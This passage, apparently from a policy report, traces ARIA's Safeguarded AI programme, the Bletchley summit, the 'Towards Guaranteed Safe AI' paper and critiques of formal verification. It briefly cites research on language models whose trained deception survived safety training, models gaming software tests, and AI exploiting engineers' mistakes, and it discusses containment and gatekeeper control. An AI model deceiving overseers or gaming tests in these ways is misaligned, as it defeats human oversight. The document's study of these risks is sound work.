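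| Emerging safety processes | A government guide to possible practices | Nothing; companies could choose among them |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the European Union | Cooperation on research and policy, with no required method of showing safety |
| Statement on safety testing | Ten countries, the European Union and ten companies | Plans for governments to develop testing and for companies to support independent evaluation |
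| Roundtable summaries | The chairs' accounts of discussions, not UK policy | Nothing |
| Chair's overall summary | The UK as chair of the summit | A return to the more ambitious ideas at later summits |

The wording that sounds most like guaranteed safe AI appears in the documents with the least force. Some governments and companies agreed on plans for testing models, and the countries attending agreed to support a scientific report led by Bengio. Participants did not decide whether a developer should have to prove a model safe, but agreed to keep discussing it.

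### Whether the summit influenced ARIA

The summit took place seven weeks after ARIA announced Dalrymple's appointment, so it does not explain why ARIA hired him. Tegmark and Omohundro's paper and the Future of Life Institute's letter do not explain it either, because both appeared in the week before the announcement, after ARIA had chosen its directors.

The declaration, the testing statement, the roundtable summaries and the main text of the discussion paper do not mention Dalrymple or his programme. ARIA is on the attendance list, which shows that the organisers wanted the agency there, but not that anyone discussed its plans.

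McLean is a more specific connection. As Chief Scientific Adviser she had a seat on ARIA's board, so she may have known about Dalrymple's plan before the summit. But the board stays out of individual programmes, and her summary reported what a group of scientists had discussed. Any of them could have asked for AI that was safe by design without having heard of Dalrymple.

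## How ARIA turned the plan into a £59 million programme

In December 2023, a month after the Bletchley summit, researchers met for the first workshop of what became Safeguarded AI. Most of the questions David Dalrymple had prepared for them were about how to combine different kinds of mathematical model. By April 2024 he had published an outline of the research area, a programme thesis and a funding call, and ARIA had promised £59 million over four years. Two years later, ARIA was shifting the programme towards cybersecurity, and Dalrymple no longer believed in the international agreement he had hoped the programme would lead to.

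### The research area and its reading list

*Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need to safely unlock transformative AI* (2023) set out the three beliefs behind Dalrymple's opportunity space, or broad research area. The first was that future AI systems would be powerful enough to transform or threaten civilisation, so people needed better ways to certify them. The second was that testing would not be reliable enough, because such systems could exploit situations beyond human experience. The third was that people would eventually be able to model, in a form humans could check, all the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends.

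The third belief is by far the boldest. Dalrymple's examples of progress were AI models used in research on cancer and nuclear fusion, which are hard problems but far narrower than a society. He had better evidence that the area was neglected, since fewer than 0.4% of papers at the top AI conferences mentioned mathematical proof or similar methods. Researchers may have overlooked proof, or tried it and given up. Dalrymple thought it was worth another try, partly because formal methods had begun to work on neural networks with more than 100 million parameters.

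His reading list for ARIA, a UK public body, included Tegmark and Omohundro's paper, an essay by Yoshua Bengio, and a forum post by Kolly and Segerie explaining the Open Agency Architecture, which was his own plan.

### The case against relying on evaluations

The programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), began with the methods that AI companies and governments were already using. Dalrymple objected to treating a low number of unsafe answers to a finite set of questions as grounds for approving a model.

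Suppose testers try 30,000 independent prompts and see no unsafe answers. If the true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of this happening would be 0.9999^30,000, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below roughly 1 in 10,000, but only for prompts of the kind they sampled.

Now suppose that 1% of real users' prompts are of a kind no tester tried, and the model fails on one in ten of them. The overall failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit the testers thought they had established. Testing another 30 million prompts like the original ones would not reveal the problem.

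Dalrymple gave two reasons to expect such gaps. Users can phrase requests in ways that testers did not think of. They can also build software that calls a model repeatedly and feeds its answers back to it, which creates far more situations than anyone could sample. He thought red-teaming had the same weakness, because even ingenious people cannot try everything, and it also takes a lot of skilled people's time. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained language models to behave deceptively and found that the deception survived safety training.

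This is a strong argument against treating a clean test record as permission to release a model, but a weaker one against the AI Safety Institute, which ran evaluations to learn about models and had said it would not designate any of them as safe.

Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that the probability of events taking an unsafe course would stay below a set limit for every starting condition in a large, possibly infinite, family. This is much more demanding than keeping the average probability low. For example, a grid controller that faces 1,000 equally likely starting conditions might work perfectly in 999 of them and always cause a blackout in the last. Its average failure rate of 0.1% would pass a test with a 1% limit on the average, but it would fail Dalrymple's standard at the same limit because the probability of a blackout in the last condition is 100%.

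Nobody can test an infinite family of conditions one at a time, so the guarantee has to come from a proof. The proof would miss any fault that engineers had left out of the model, just as testing misses faults that only untried prompts would reveal. But the proof's assumptions are written down, so other people can look for omissions before anyone relies on it.

### The gatekeeper, step by step

At the launch, ARIA described the gatekeeper as an AI that would understand the risks of other AI systems and keep them within agreed limits. TNW's *'British DARPA' to build AI gatekeepers for 'quantitative safety guarantees'* (2024) called it a "digital sentinel". The thesis describes something less like a guard and more like a production line. For an electricity grid, it might work as follows:

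1. Engineers copy an existing frontier model and train the copies to help write a mathematical model of the grid, using scientific papers, measurements and conversations with experts.
2. Another copy helps the people affected to discuss risks and benefits, and turns their decisions into a safety specification.
3. People review every proposed change to the model and the specification, much as programmers review one another's code.
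4. Developers train an AI controller to run the grid in a way that is easy to verify.
5. A further AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification, and produces a proof certificate.
6. A simple program, which people have already verified, checks the certificate. The operators use the controller only if the check succeeds.

Dalrymple would limit the AI systems in the first two steps to roughly human ability, but the controller and the system searching for proofs could be far more capable than any person. Since the checker will reject a bad proof, most of the risk of human error is in the third step.

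The thesis also allows for a controller that is too complicated to verify in advance. The operators would pair it with a simpler backup that they could verify. Before each action, software would check that the backup could still return the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the check failed or took too long, the backup would take over. The backup need not run the grid efficiently, as long as it keeps the grid safe.

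This proposal was more modest than the Open Agency Architecture. Dalrymple promised to demonstrate the method in at least one narrow field where full use might be worth billions of pounds. ARIA noted that balancing Britain's power grid had cost £7 billion in 2022–23, so even a small improvement could save a lot of money. Dalrymple looked for fields that scientists already understood fairly well, where the main difficulty was the number of interacting parts. Electricity, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks all seemed promising.

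### What a specification might look like

The thesis gives one sample specification, written in logical notation. In words, it is:

Probability (the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000

Applying it means comparing two hypothetical runs of the world model with the same weather, accidents and other chance events. The AI acts in the first run and does nothing in the second. The pair counts against the AI if at least one person is harmed in the first run but not in the second.

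Suppose there are 100,000 such pairs. In 300 of them, the same people are harmed whether or not the AI acts, so these don't count. In another eight, somebody is harmed only because the AI acted. That is a rate of 0.8 in 10,000, so the AI passes. With 12 such cases, the rate would be 1.2 in 10,000 and the AI would fail, even if it had prevented harm in 500 other pairs, because the specification doesn't count harm the AI prevents.

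It also counts a run that injures a thousand people as a single bad run, the same as a run that injures one. Preventing large disasters in particular would need a second specification with a lower limit.

Using "doing nothing" as the baseline causes a more serious problem. If a grid controller did nothing and nobody else stepped in, the power might fail and hospital patients might die. The AI could then cause the same patients' deaths in some other way without breaking the rule, because they would have come to harm anyway. For a grid, the existing control system would probably be a sensible baseline. Dalrymple offered the formula only as an example, and in a later revision of *Safeguarded AI* (2024) he pointed to research on defining and measuring harm. Still, the example shows how much depends on choices that a proof checker cannot assess.

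### Why rivals might accept the slower path

Dalrymple's much larger aim, beyond a better-run grid, was for the programme to help convince scientists around the world that people could get valuable work from advanced AI while using it only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. Under his plan, these systems would eventually defend humanity against dangerous AI, and people could then safely remove the restrictions. He thought rival developers or governments might agree to the restrictions if they lasted less than 15 years and kept more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI in the meantime.

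These numbers came from a simple two-player game in which each player can either keep to the guaranteed path or build mainstream AI without such limits. Dalrymple gave mainstream AI a 50% chance of a catastrophic accident, which would leave both players with nothing. A player who breaks the agreement will almost certainly win the race, so their expected payoff is about half the value of unconstrained AI, or 0.5.

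A player who keeps the agreement receives a fraction of that value for some years and all of it afterwards. Dalrymple discounted future value at 5.33% a year, the US interest rate at the time. If the wait lasts ten years and the players receive 16.9% of the value during it, the payoff is about 0.66. Neither player then gains by breaking the agreement alone, so keeping it is a Nash equilibrium. The table applies the same calculation to his other cases, leaving out small terms such as any accident risk that remains on the guaranteed path.

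| Case | Wait | Value kept during the wait | Payoff from keeping the agreement | Better than 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How he thought people saw the path in 2024 | 30 years | 3% | 0.23 | No |
| How they might see it after a successful programme | 13 years | 6% | 0.54 | Yes, narrowly |
| Exactly at his stated limits | 15 years | 5% | 0.49 | Not quite |
| What he expected to be true after a successful programme | 10 years | 16.9% | 0.66 | Yes |

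The weakest assumption is probably the 50% chance of an accident. Dalrymple defended it mathematically as the least confident assumption available, rather than estimating it from evidence. If the players put the risk at 10%, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9, and no case in the table comes close to that value. He recognised that the result depended on this number and included a graph of how the game changes with it. But the agreement holds only if the players share his fear, and a programme on mathematical modelling was unlikely to change how much they feared AI.

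He also assumed that whoever came second on the guaranteed path would get at least 99% of what the winner got, because the project would be multilateral. The winner would have to be very generous for this to hold. The game also has only two equal players, while in practice many companies and governments would have to agree.

Even under these assumptions, cooperation isn't the only stable outcome. If each player expects the other to race, both will race. Each therefore needs some way to check on the other, and Dalrymple hoped proof certificates would eventually let rivals verify one another's AI systems. This was one reason he wanted the basic tools to be open source. But a certificate can only show that a particular system meets its specification, so a rival could still be hiding a second system.

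The waiting times and economic values in the table were Dalrymple's guesses. Nobody had yet built a gatekeeper, so there was no record to base them on.

### The launch and the first funding call

ARIA launched the programme on 11 April 2024. The first funding call is dated 11 April, TNW reported the launch the same day, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) gives the call's deadline as 28 May. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) is dated 12 November but describes the call as "now live". The November date may be when ARIA moved the text to a new website.

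Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas and gave each the job of refuting a common objection:

- **Scaffolding** would answer the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Researchers would develop a language for models, specifications and proofs, then build the software to use it.
- **Machine learning** would answer the claim that provably safe systems could not compete. One organisation would train AI systems to write models, find proofs and control complex systems.
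- **Applications** would answer the claim that nobody would use such systems. Teams would work with industries and eventually put a system into service.

ARIA started with theory because most of the thesis depended on progress there, according to its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). ARIA offered up to £3.5 million for the first year, about 6% of the total budget, and expected to make 10 to 16 awards. It estimated that a second phase would cost another £1.9 million.

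The researchers' main product would be a dissertation-length document defining a common mathematical language. Engineers model power lines, epidemics and business processes in different ways, yet these systems affect one another. For instance, a lockdown changes the demand for electricity, and a new vaccine can end the lockdown. Dalrymple wanted a language that would let people connect these models without rewriting them. He compared the ambition to Edgar Codd's 1970 work, which became the basis of modern databases.

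Many of the approaches ARIA said it would welcome came from category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine. It is well suited to joining models together, but few AI researchers know it. ARIA stressed that people from other fields could apply, and was also interested in funding teachers and video makers to explain the more obscure mathematics to engineers.

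Applicants could choose one important part of the problem and define success for themselves, for example as proving three properties of a new mathematical construction. They could also change direction after talking to Dalrymple. ARIA planned to ask all the researchers, twice a year and in confidence, how useful they found one another's work. This was a sensible way to get specialists to cooperate, but a poor test of whether their mathematics would make an AI system safer.

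### Who won the theory awards

ARIA made 22 awards, six more than the most it had expected. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 13 led by people at UK universities. Oxford had three, University College London had two, and Edinburgh, York, Southampton, Bristol, Birmingham, Sussex, Manchester and Kent had one each. Researchers in Tallinn led two awards and a researcher in Pisa led one. The other six went to independent researchers and small organisations, including Topos Research UK and the Glasgow Lab for AI Verification.

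The awards drew heavily on existing work in category theory, logic and formal verification. At Oxford, Sam Staton's team would apply category theory to probability, and Alessandro Abate's team would develop certificates for AI agents. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham worked on proofs about systems that involve chance, and Fabio Zanasi at University College London studied diagrams for calculating with probabilities. The University of Oxford valued its three awards at £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000, a total of just over £1 million. That was more than a quarter of the sum ARIA had originally offered for the first year.

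Dalrymple already knew much of this work. His thesis cites papers by at least nine of the project leaders. His questions for the December 2023 workshop mention six researchers' approaches to diagrams by name, and four of those researchers later led funded projects. This overlap need not indicate favouritism, because the field is small and a director who hadn't read its leading researchers would have been poorly prepared to fund it. It does suggest that the call mainly gave existing specialists a new purpose and drew few new people into the subject.

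One award did go to someone from the online AI safety community, Vanessa Kosoy. She had helped develop the infra-Bayesian mathematics in Dalrymple's earlier plan, and she led a project at the Association of Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER). By August 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed seven of the 22 projects as closed, including Kosoy's, and the other 15 as active.

ARIA's money therefore went mostly to mathematicians and computer scientists in universities. Few of them had taken part in the debate over AI policy, and none of the 22 projects was meant to test the leading companies' models. ARIA later funded six teams to work on social questions, including how the people affected should agree on acceptable risks.

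### The promise to work with AISI

In the thesis, Dalrymple said ARIA would coordinate with the AI Safety Institute before the launch "to identify any potential areas of collaboration". This was a fairly weak promise, because ARIA could have kept it by holding one meeting, even if the two bodies found nothing to work on together.

In the later revision, he called the two bodies' work "deeply complementary". The Institute did technical work that directly informed policy, while ARIA funded basic research that might open up new options in three to ten years. He also planned to contribute to the Institute's study of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A proof certificate could form part of a safety case, as long as the argument also explained why people should trust the world model.

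Neither ARIA nor AISI seems to have announced a result of the planned coordination. The revised thesis still described it as something ARIA would do before launch, although the programme had already launched. AISI's early progress reports and ARIA's main updates on the programme in 2025 and 2026 mention no joint work. Staff may well have talked to one another, and some of Dalrymple's ideas may have reached AISI that way. But no known joint project, shared budget or published safety case connects Safeguarded AI with AISI.

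### The revised thesis and the cancelled £18 million grant

Dalrymple had also changed the thesis's subtitle from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "constructing safety by design" and relaxed what the machine-learning team had to prove. He had originally wanted the team to prove firm upper limits on the probability of harm. He now also allowed estimates that were certain to be correct only with unlimited computing time, provided the developers searched for the worst cases as well. The revision made the research more feasible, but such an estimate could still be wrong when an operator relied on it, which weakened the kind of guarantee that had distinguished the programme from ordinary testing.

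The largest single award in the plan, £18 million, was for the machine-learning work. In April 2025, ARIA invited proposals from new teams and from existing organisations willing to set up a non-profit (ARIA, 2025). The winner would need very strong security, because a method for making AI obey any specification would also work for a harmful one. ARIA paid a handful of teams to develop full proposals, then opened the main competition to everyone, with a deadline of 1 October (ARIA, 2025).

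ARIA stopped the competition shortly before applications closed. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple said that leading AI models had improved faster than he expected. He now thought they would soon acquire many of the skills the £18 million was supposed to develop. He told colleagues that he would probably not choose a winner. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did Ilan Gur, the chief executive, on a call soon afterwards.

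The episode illustrates the freedom that the 2022 Act gave ARIA. Three or four people dropped nearly a third of a £59 million programme after a couple of conversations, and Dalrymple's account does not mention asking a minister or an official. The decision presumably disappointed the teams that had spent months on their proposals.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple now wanted these to cover software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents as well as physical systems. His first idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly rely on the public internet. He also hoped AI companies would use the tools to train their models. A model can sometimes pass software tests by cheating, but this is much harder when a checker requires a proof covering every case.

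ARIA changed its work on applications soon afterwards. The first phase had been worth £5.4 million, according to Funds for Companies' *ARIA Funding Call for Safeguarded AI (United Kingdom)* (2024). One team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and modelled how the chains worked. ARIA let the existing projects finish but dropped the planned second phase and turned to cybersecurity instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan had assumed companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, and that this proved wrong. A safer way to use advanced AI is less valuable if anyone can get the same abilities without it.

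| Part of the programme | Money announced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Up to £3.5 million for the first year, and an estimated £1.9 million for the second phase | 22 awards; 15 still active in August 2026 |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one organisation | Cancelled in 2025; the money moved to tools |
| Applications in physical systems | £5.4 million for the first phase | Existing projects continued; ARIA dropped the second phase |
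| Applications in cybersecurity | £22 million | Eight projects in 2026 |

### Dalrymple's change of mind

In spring 2026 Dalrymple stepped down as programme director and became a technical adviser. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before it began, replaced him. ARIA said existing contracts for the tools would not change.

According to The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple had put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 70% in 2022 but now put it below 5%. He told The Cognitive Revolution that all his work between 2022 and 2025 was based on the idea that countries would coordinate and use AI only through safe methods, which he no longer thought was politically feasible. One reason was a report that China was trying to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking machines, which gave its leaders grounds to believe they could win a race. Another was that companies and governments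 did not think the risk was high enough to justify slowing down.

His own 2024 game gives the same answer. If the chance of an accident is only 5%, a player who breaks the agreement can expect about 0.95, while keeping it was worth only 0.66 even in his most hopeful case. His estimate of catastrophe covers more than accidents, so the two numbers aren't quite the same, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much.

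He still considered the technical approach sound. He thought that, given enough time, people could keep a superintelligent system in a secure container and ask it only for solutions it could prove were the single best ones. That would leave it no room to hide anything harmful in its reply. He guessed that tasks suited to this method produced between 5% and 12% of GDP. But to prevent dangerous AI, the method needed to be ready already, and he expected useful tools only at the end of 2027.

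Dalrymple was more hopeful mainly because recent models had begun to give wise answers to questions he had been asking each new model for years. He now expected many AI systems to be well-meaning, and thought they could use proofs to establish trust and defend people against the dangerous ones. This kind of evidence is awkward for him, because the central complaint of his 2024 thesis was that good answers to a sample of questions reveal little about what a model will do elsewhere. He admitted that he could not pass his evidence on, and encouraged people to talk to the models for themselves.

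### The May 2026 thesis

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, a new programme thesis published in May 2026, said ARIA would change direction and concentrate on making society more resilient, because AI had advanced faster than ARIA expected and "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The thesis omitted the strategic argument that had filled an appendix in 2024.

Much of the mathematics remained. Ammann still wanted a common language for different kinds of model, and still gave as an example of a specification a limit on harm compared with doing nothing. The theorists' long document defining this language was due in September 2026. Dalrymple said programmers had started on a database for storing and checking proofs. Ammann expected that AI agents would be the main users of these tools and that people would check the specifications and assumptions.

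The eight cybersecurity projects, worth £22 million, range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Formal verification is more likely to work in this field. Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive after Gur, had earlier led a DARPA programme in which verified software withstood determined attacks, including on a helicopter that could carry a crew. Engineers who verify software must still make assumptions about the hardware and the attacker, but they can usually specify what the software must never do without first modelling human society, which was the most doubtful part of Dalrymple's plan.

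## The 2024 coalition paper and Yoshua Bengio's government roles

In May 2024, a month after ARIA launched Safeguarded AI, David Dalrymple and 16 other researchers published the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which included no experiments or working system. The researchers had been pursuing separate ideas about proof and AI, and in the paper they agreed on one name and one definition. Yoshua Bengio, the best known of them, was already chairing a scientific report for the UK government, and in August he took a post on Dalrymple's programme.

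### Seven agendas under one label

Dalrymple and colleagues gave seven pieces of work as central examples of guaranteed safe AI, all by people who co-wrote the paper. They included Dalrymple's programme thesis and Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for chips that require proofs. Christian Szegedy, of Elon Musk's company xAI, wanted AI to translate the mathematical literature into formal statements and then prove them. Sanjit Seshia of Berkeley favoured defining safety for a whole system. Engineers can define a car crash, for example, even if they can't formally define what it means for the car's camera software to recognise a pedestrian. Bengio wanted AI that would weigh many scientific theories against the evidence. The other two were by Stuart Russell and by Jeannette Wing of Columbia University.

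The authors made room for all this by grading each of the three components on a scale.

| Component | Low on the scale | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | A trained simulator that nobody can inspect | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | No model at all, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
| Safety specification (0–7) | The opinions of a pool of human judges | Logical rules that use neural networks to recognise human concepts | Everything people might want, in every context |
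| Verifier (0–10) | Improvised tests | Automated attempts to make the system fail | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks the approaches in levels, by how much safety each would provide if it worked, regardless of whether anyone could build it. A developer could mix levels, for instance by modelling a sensor very strictly and the people around it more loosely.

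The lower half of the verifier scale covers methods that the AI Safety Institute (AISI) was using, such as standard tests and red-teaming. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* trested evaluations as a weaker form of assurance that could be used alongside proofs. It put strong guarantees at level 8 and above, where a developer at least knows how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked. But its formal definition also accepts some guarantees from levels 6 and 7, which become reliable only with unlimited computing time. A researcher could therefore endorse "guaranteed safe AI" without promising a guarantee that an operator could use.

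Some of their arguments would have interested regulators as much as engineers. A testing team has to repeat its work for every new model, whereas developers could reuse a good specification and many of the tools for checking it, which might give companies less reason to cut corners. The authors also noted that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. The comparison is encouraging, but the authors feared that an advanced AI system, unlike a bridge, might look for mistakes in its engineers' calculations.

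### How the authors came together

Nora Ammann and Ben Goldhaber, who co-wrote the paper, described its origins in a 2024 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*. Goldhaber worked at FAR AI, an organisation that helps new safety research get started. He said that Dalrymple, Bengio, Tegmark and others had realised at the Bletchley Park summit how much their ideas were converging. He and Ammann then coordinated the project, which included a series of workshops. Dalrymple and Joar Skalse, a researcher at Oxford, led the drafting.

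The paper's acknowledgements support this account. Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and Dalrymple thank AISI there for hosting the summit, which they call "a key causal factor in this paper's creation". All four were therefore at Bletchley, a fact the official list of organisations does not show. AISI launched only on the summit's second day, so they were probably thanking the Taskforce staff who became AISI.

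The government helped supporters of safety proofs find one another at Bletchley, although the summit's own agreements were about testing. The idea of a coalition paper predated the summit, as the 2023 roadmap for Dalrymple's plan had called for a position paper with famous authors.

The table sorts the 17 by their known ties to British public bodies when the paper appeared.

| Main tie in May 2024 | Authors |
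|---|---|
| ARIA staff | Dalrymple |
| Oxford researchers | Skalse, Alessandro Abate |
| Advisers on work for the UK government | Bengio, Russell |
| None given in the paper | Ammann, Clark Barrett, Goldhaber, Joe Halpern, Omohundro, Seshia, Szegedy, Tegmark, Joshua Tenenbaum, Wing, Ding Zhao, Tan Zhi-Xuan |

A few of them had more than one connection. Dalrymple was also advising on Bengio's government report. Ammann signed for a small research organisation but was already helping to run Safeguarded AI, and Abate later led one of ARIA's theory projects. A university post at Oxford is a weak tie to government. Nobody signed for AISI or its parent department, and most of the authors worked in the United States. The authors thanked Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the Taskforce's work on cyber-attacks, for feedback, but this doesn't show that Taskforce staff supported the paper.

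Dalrymple gave his ARIA email address for correspondence and listed ARIA as his affiliation, which put a British public agency first in a list of institutions that included MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Academics normally name their employer this way, and it did not make the paper ARIA policy. ARIA had announced the £59 million in April, so the paper cannot explain the funding. It was more useful afterwards, as evidence that serious scientists shared the ideas behind Dalrymple's programme.

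### Can anyone model a virus, or a person?

Andrew Dickson published the most detailed criticism, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, in August 2024. He argued that people can prove things about systems of symbols but not about the physical world. His example was the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but nobody had proved that the rover would land safely. One analysis he cited attributed about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of the risk.

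Dickson thought biology would be much harder. The coalition paper suggests an AI system that could verify, for any DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful uses stayed below a set limit. According to Dickson, predicting what a new virus would do to someone would mean simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need detailed starting measurements of the body.

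Ammann answered him and other critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She wrote that a model can be vague as long as its claims are true. For example, guaranteeing that a virus cannot infect people does not require predicting how often a patient will cough. Researchers could compare every protein the virus makes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This test would also block some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepted that a full defence based on this idea was too hard for current methods.

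Her answer makes the problem much smaller, partly by changing it. A test for whether a virus can enter a cell would miss a harm Dickson had mentioned, in which somebody inserts DNA directly into a person's cells. It would also miss sequences that help make toxic chemicals, which the coalition paper's example covers.

Another co-author, evidently Omohundro, gave a different answer in a comment under Ammann's post. He said that he and Tegmark had never proposed a machine that would decide which sequences were safe. A biosafety board might approve a list of sequences, and the proof would cover only whether the DNA synthesis machine kept to it. That is far easier to prove, but it leaves the biology to the board and does little for a scientist with a new sequence. It also differs from the proposal in the coalition paper. Because the authors used the same label for different designs, a critic who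 refuted one could always meet someone defending another.

Human behaviour raises a similar problem. Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that anyone could build an accurate and understandable model of people. They proposed listing the things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case. A self-driving car, for example, would have to be safe whether a pedestrian waits or steps into the road. This works if the list is fairly short, but a car that had to be safe whatever a pedestrian might conceivably do would hardly move.

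Ammann later narrowed the claim. She thought the approach suited electricity grids, supply chains and some research, but not problems that depend on what particular individuals do. She also considered it unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. The narrower claim is reasonable, but it excludes the kind of AI that most people were using in 2024 and that AISI spent much of its time testing.

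### What the guarantee is worth if the model may be wrong

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, objected that "safety in an open world cannot be proved", because nobody can fully measure their own ignorance. The coalition's general defence was that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world.

They also gave a formula to account for uncertainty about the model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and a proof covers n steps, the system should meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

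If a grid controller acts once a minute and ε is 1 in 10,000, the formula gives at least 0.9999^1,000, or roughly 90%, over 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours). Over a week it gives only about 36%. The true probability could be much higher, since an error in the model need not cause an accident. The example shows why Dickson expected guarantees to cover only short periods, and why the authors suggested that operators verify a system again at regular intervals. The proof also doesn't provide ε, so somebody has to estimate it from evidence, and there may be very little evidence for a new situation.

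Dickson also pointed out that a customer or a rival government may have a valid proof about a machine and still not know whether it describes the machine in front of them. This is a problem for international agreements. Ammann suggested using cryptography to tie a certificate to a particular system, but agreed that people would also need to trust the hardware. Dalrymple's hope that rivals could check one another's AI therefore depended on secure chips as well as mathematics.

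They also disagreed about how much AI would help. Dickson expected it to speed up the search for proofs, but thought modelling and specification were the harder work. If only a superintelligent system could do that work, the work would come too late to make such systems safe. Ammann expected much narrower AI assistants to help experts write the models. AI has since become far better at proving theorems, as both expected, but that progress does not show whether it can write a trustworthy model of a society.

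The critic closest to the paper was Zac Hatfield-Dodds, whom the authors had thanked for his feedback. In a talk that October, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he said he liked formal verification but thought that many papers "substantially over-claim" (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024). A commenter under Ammann's reply, apparently Hatfield-Dodds, had attended the workshop where the paper was drafted and been offered co-authorship, but did not believe its core claims.

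This commenter complained that advocates talked about narrow, well-understood fields when asked whether the method was feasible, but about powerful AI when asked why it mattered. The commenter called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Someone else replied that the paper was less than a year old and that ARIA was funding projects that should serve as tests. That was a fair defence of the timetable, but it also meant that the coalition did not yet have this evidence and was relying on ARIA's programme to provide it.

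### Bengio's research and his three UK roles

Bengio called his own approach the "cautious scientist". In the podcast, Ammann described it as an AI system that would use the available data and scientific theories to work out how far to trust each possible model of the world. The exact calculation would usually take a computer far too long, so Bengio wanted to train neural networks to approximate it. The approximation should improve with more training.

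Suppose the system gives three theories probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, and the chance that an action causes serious harm is 0.1%, 1% and 40% under each theory respectively. A system that relied only on the most likely theory would estimate the risk at 0.1%. Averaging over all three gives (0.70 × 0.1%) + (0.25 × 1%) + (0.05 × 40%), or about 2.3%, with 2 percentage points coming from the least likely theory. Dalrymple's original plan would have used the worst figure, 40%, to avoid having to judge how likely each theory was. The two men wanted similar guarantees but disagreed, or at least started from different positions, on how much to rely on such judgements.

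| Date | Bengio's role in the UK | His research and Dalrymple's programme |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Joins the Taskforce's advisory board | ARIA announces Dalrymple's appointment four days later |
| November 2023 | Agrees to chair the "State of the Science" report | He and Dalrymple compare their ideas at Bletchley |
| By the end of 2023 | No new role | Dalrymple includes an essay by Bengio in his reading list for ARIA |
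| April 2024 | No new role | ARIA launches Safeguarded AI |
| May 2024 | Interim report appears | The coalition paper cites a 2024 text by Bengio for his approach |
| August 2024 | Becomes Scientific Director of Safeguarded AI | ARIA links the programme to his "cautious scientist" work |

Bengio's Taskforce role was advisory. On the last day of the summit, the UK government announced in *“State of the Science” Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) that it had also commissioned him to chair the report. He and his colleagues were to summarise existing research on the most advanced AI, without producing new material or recommending policy. As chair, he could therefore include proof-based research in the survey but could not ask ministers to fund it. In *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio compared the exercise with the work of the Intergovernmental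 Panel on Climate Change.

His third role gave him much more freedom to promote it. ARIA announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) that he would give scientific and strategic advice across the programme, particularly on machine learning and applications. Dalrymple remained programme director. The following year, ARIA cancelled its £18 million grant for the programme's machine learning work, which was the part closest to Bengio's own research.

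### What the interim report concluded about guarantees

The interim version of the government report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), came out in the week before the Seoul summit, according to the UK government's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the report, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center led the writing. The 26 senior advisers included Russell, Dietterich and Dalrymple, who was listed under ARIA. Angela McLean, the government's Chief Scientific Adviser, represented the UK on a separate expert panel.

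AISI hosted the secretariat, so Dalrymple's role as an adviser is the clearest documented link between him and an AISI project. However, that project surveyed the whole field and had no formal connection with Safeguarded AI.

The writers discussed guarantees briefly in their chapter on technical ways to reduce risk. They saw the advantage of mathematical guarantees over trial and error, but concluded that practically useful, provable guarantees were not possible with existing general-purpose models and methods. They reached a similar conclusion about proving that a model could resist every possible attack. They also discussed having neural networks produce explanations that people could verify, but nobody yet knew how to do this efficiently.

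They also considered nuclear power, where operators must keep the estimated chance of a radioactive release beyond the plant below one in a million. They liked that a publicly accountable body can set such a limit openly. Applying the same method to general-purpose AI would be harder, partly because harms such as bias and misinformation may be impossible to quantify. Since no single method provided even a partial guarantee, they suggested using several imperfect defences together.

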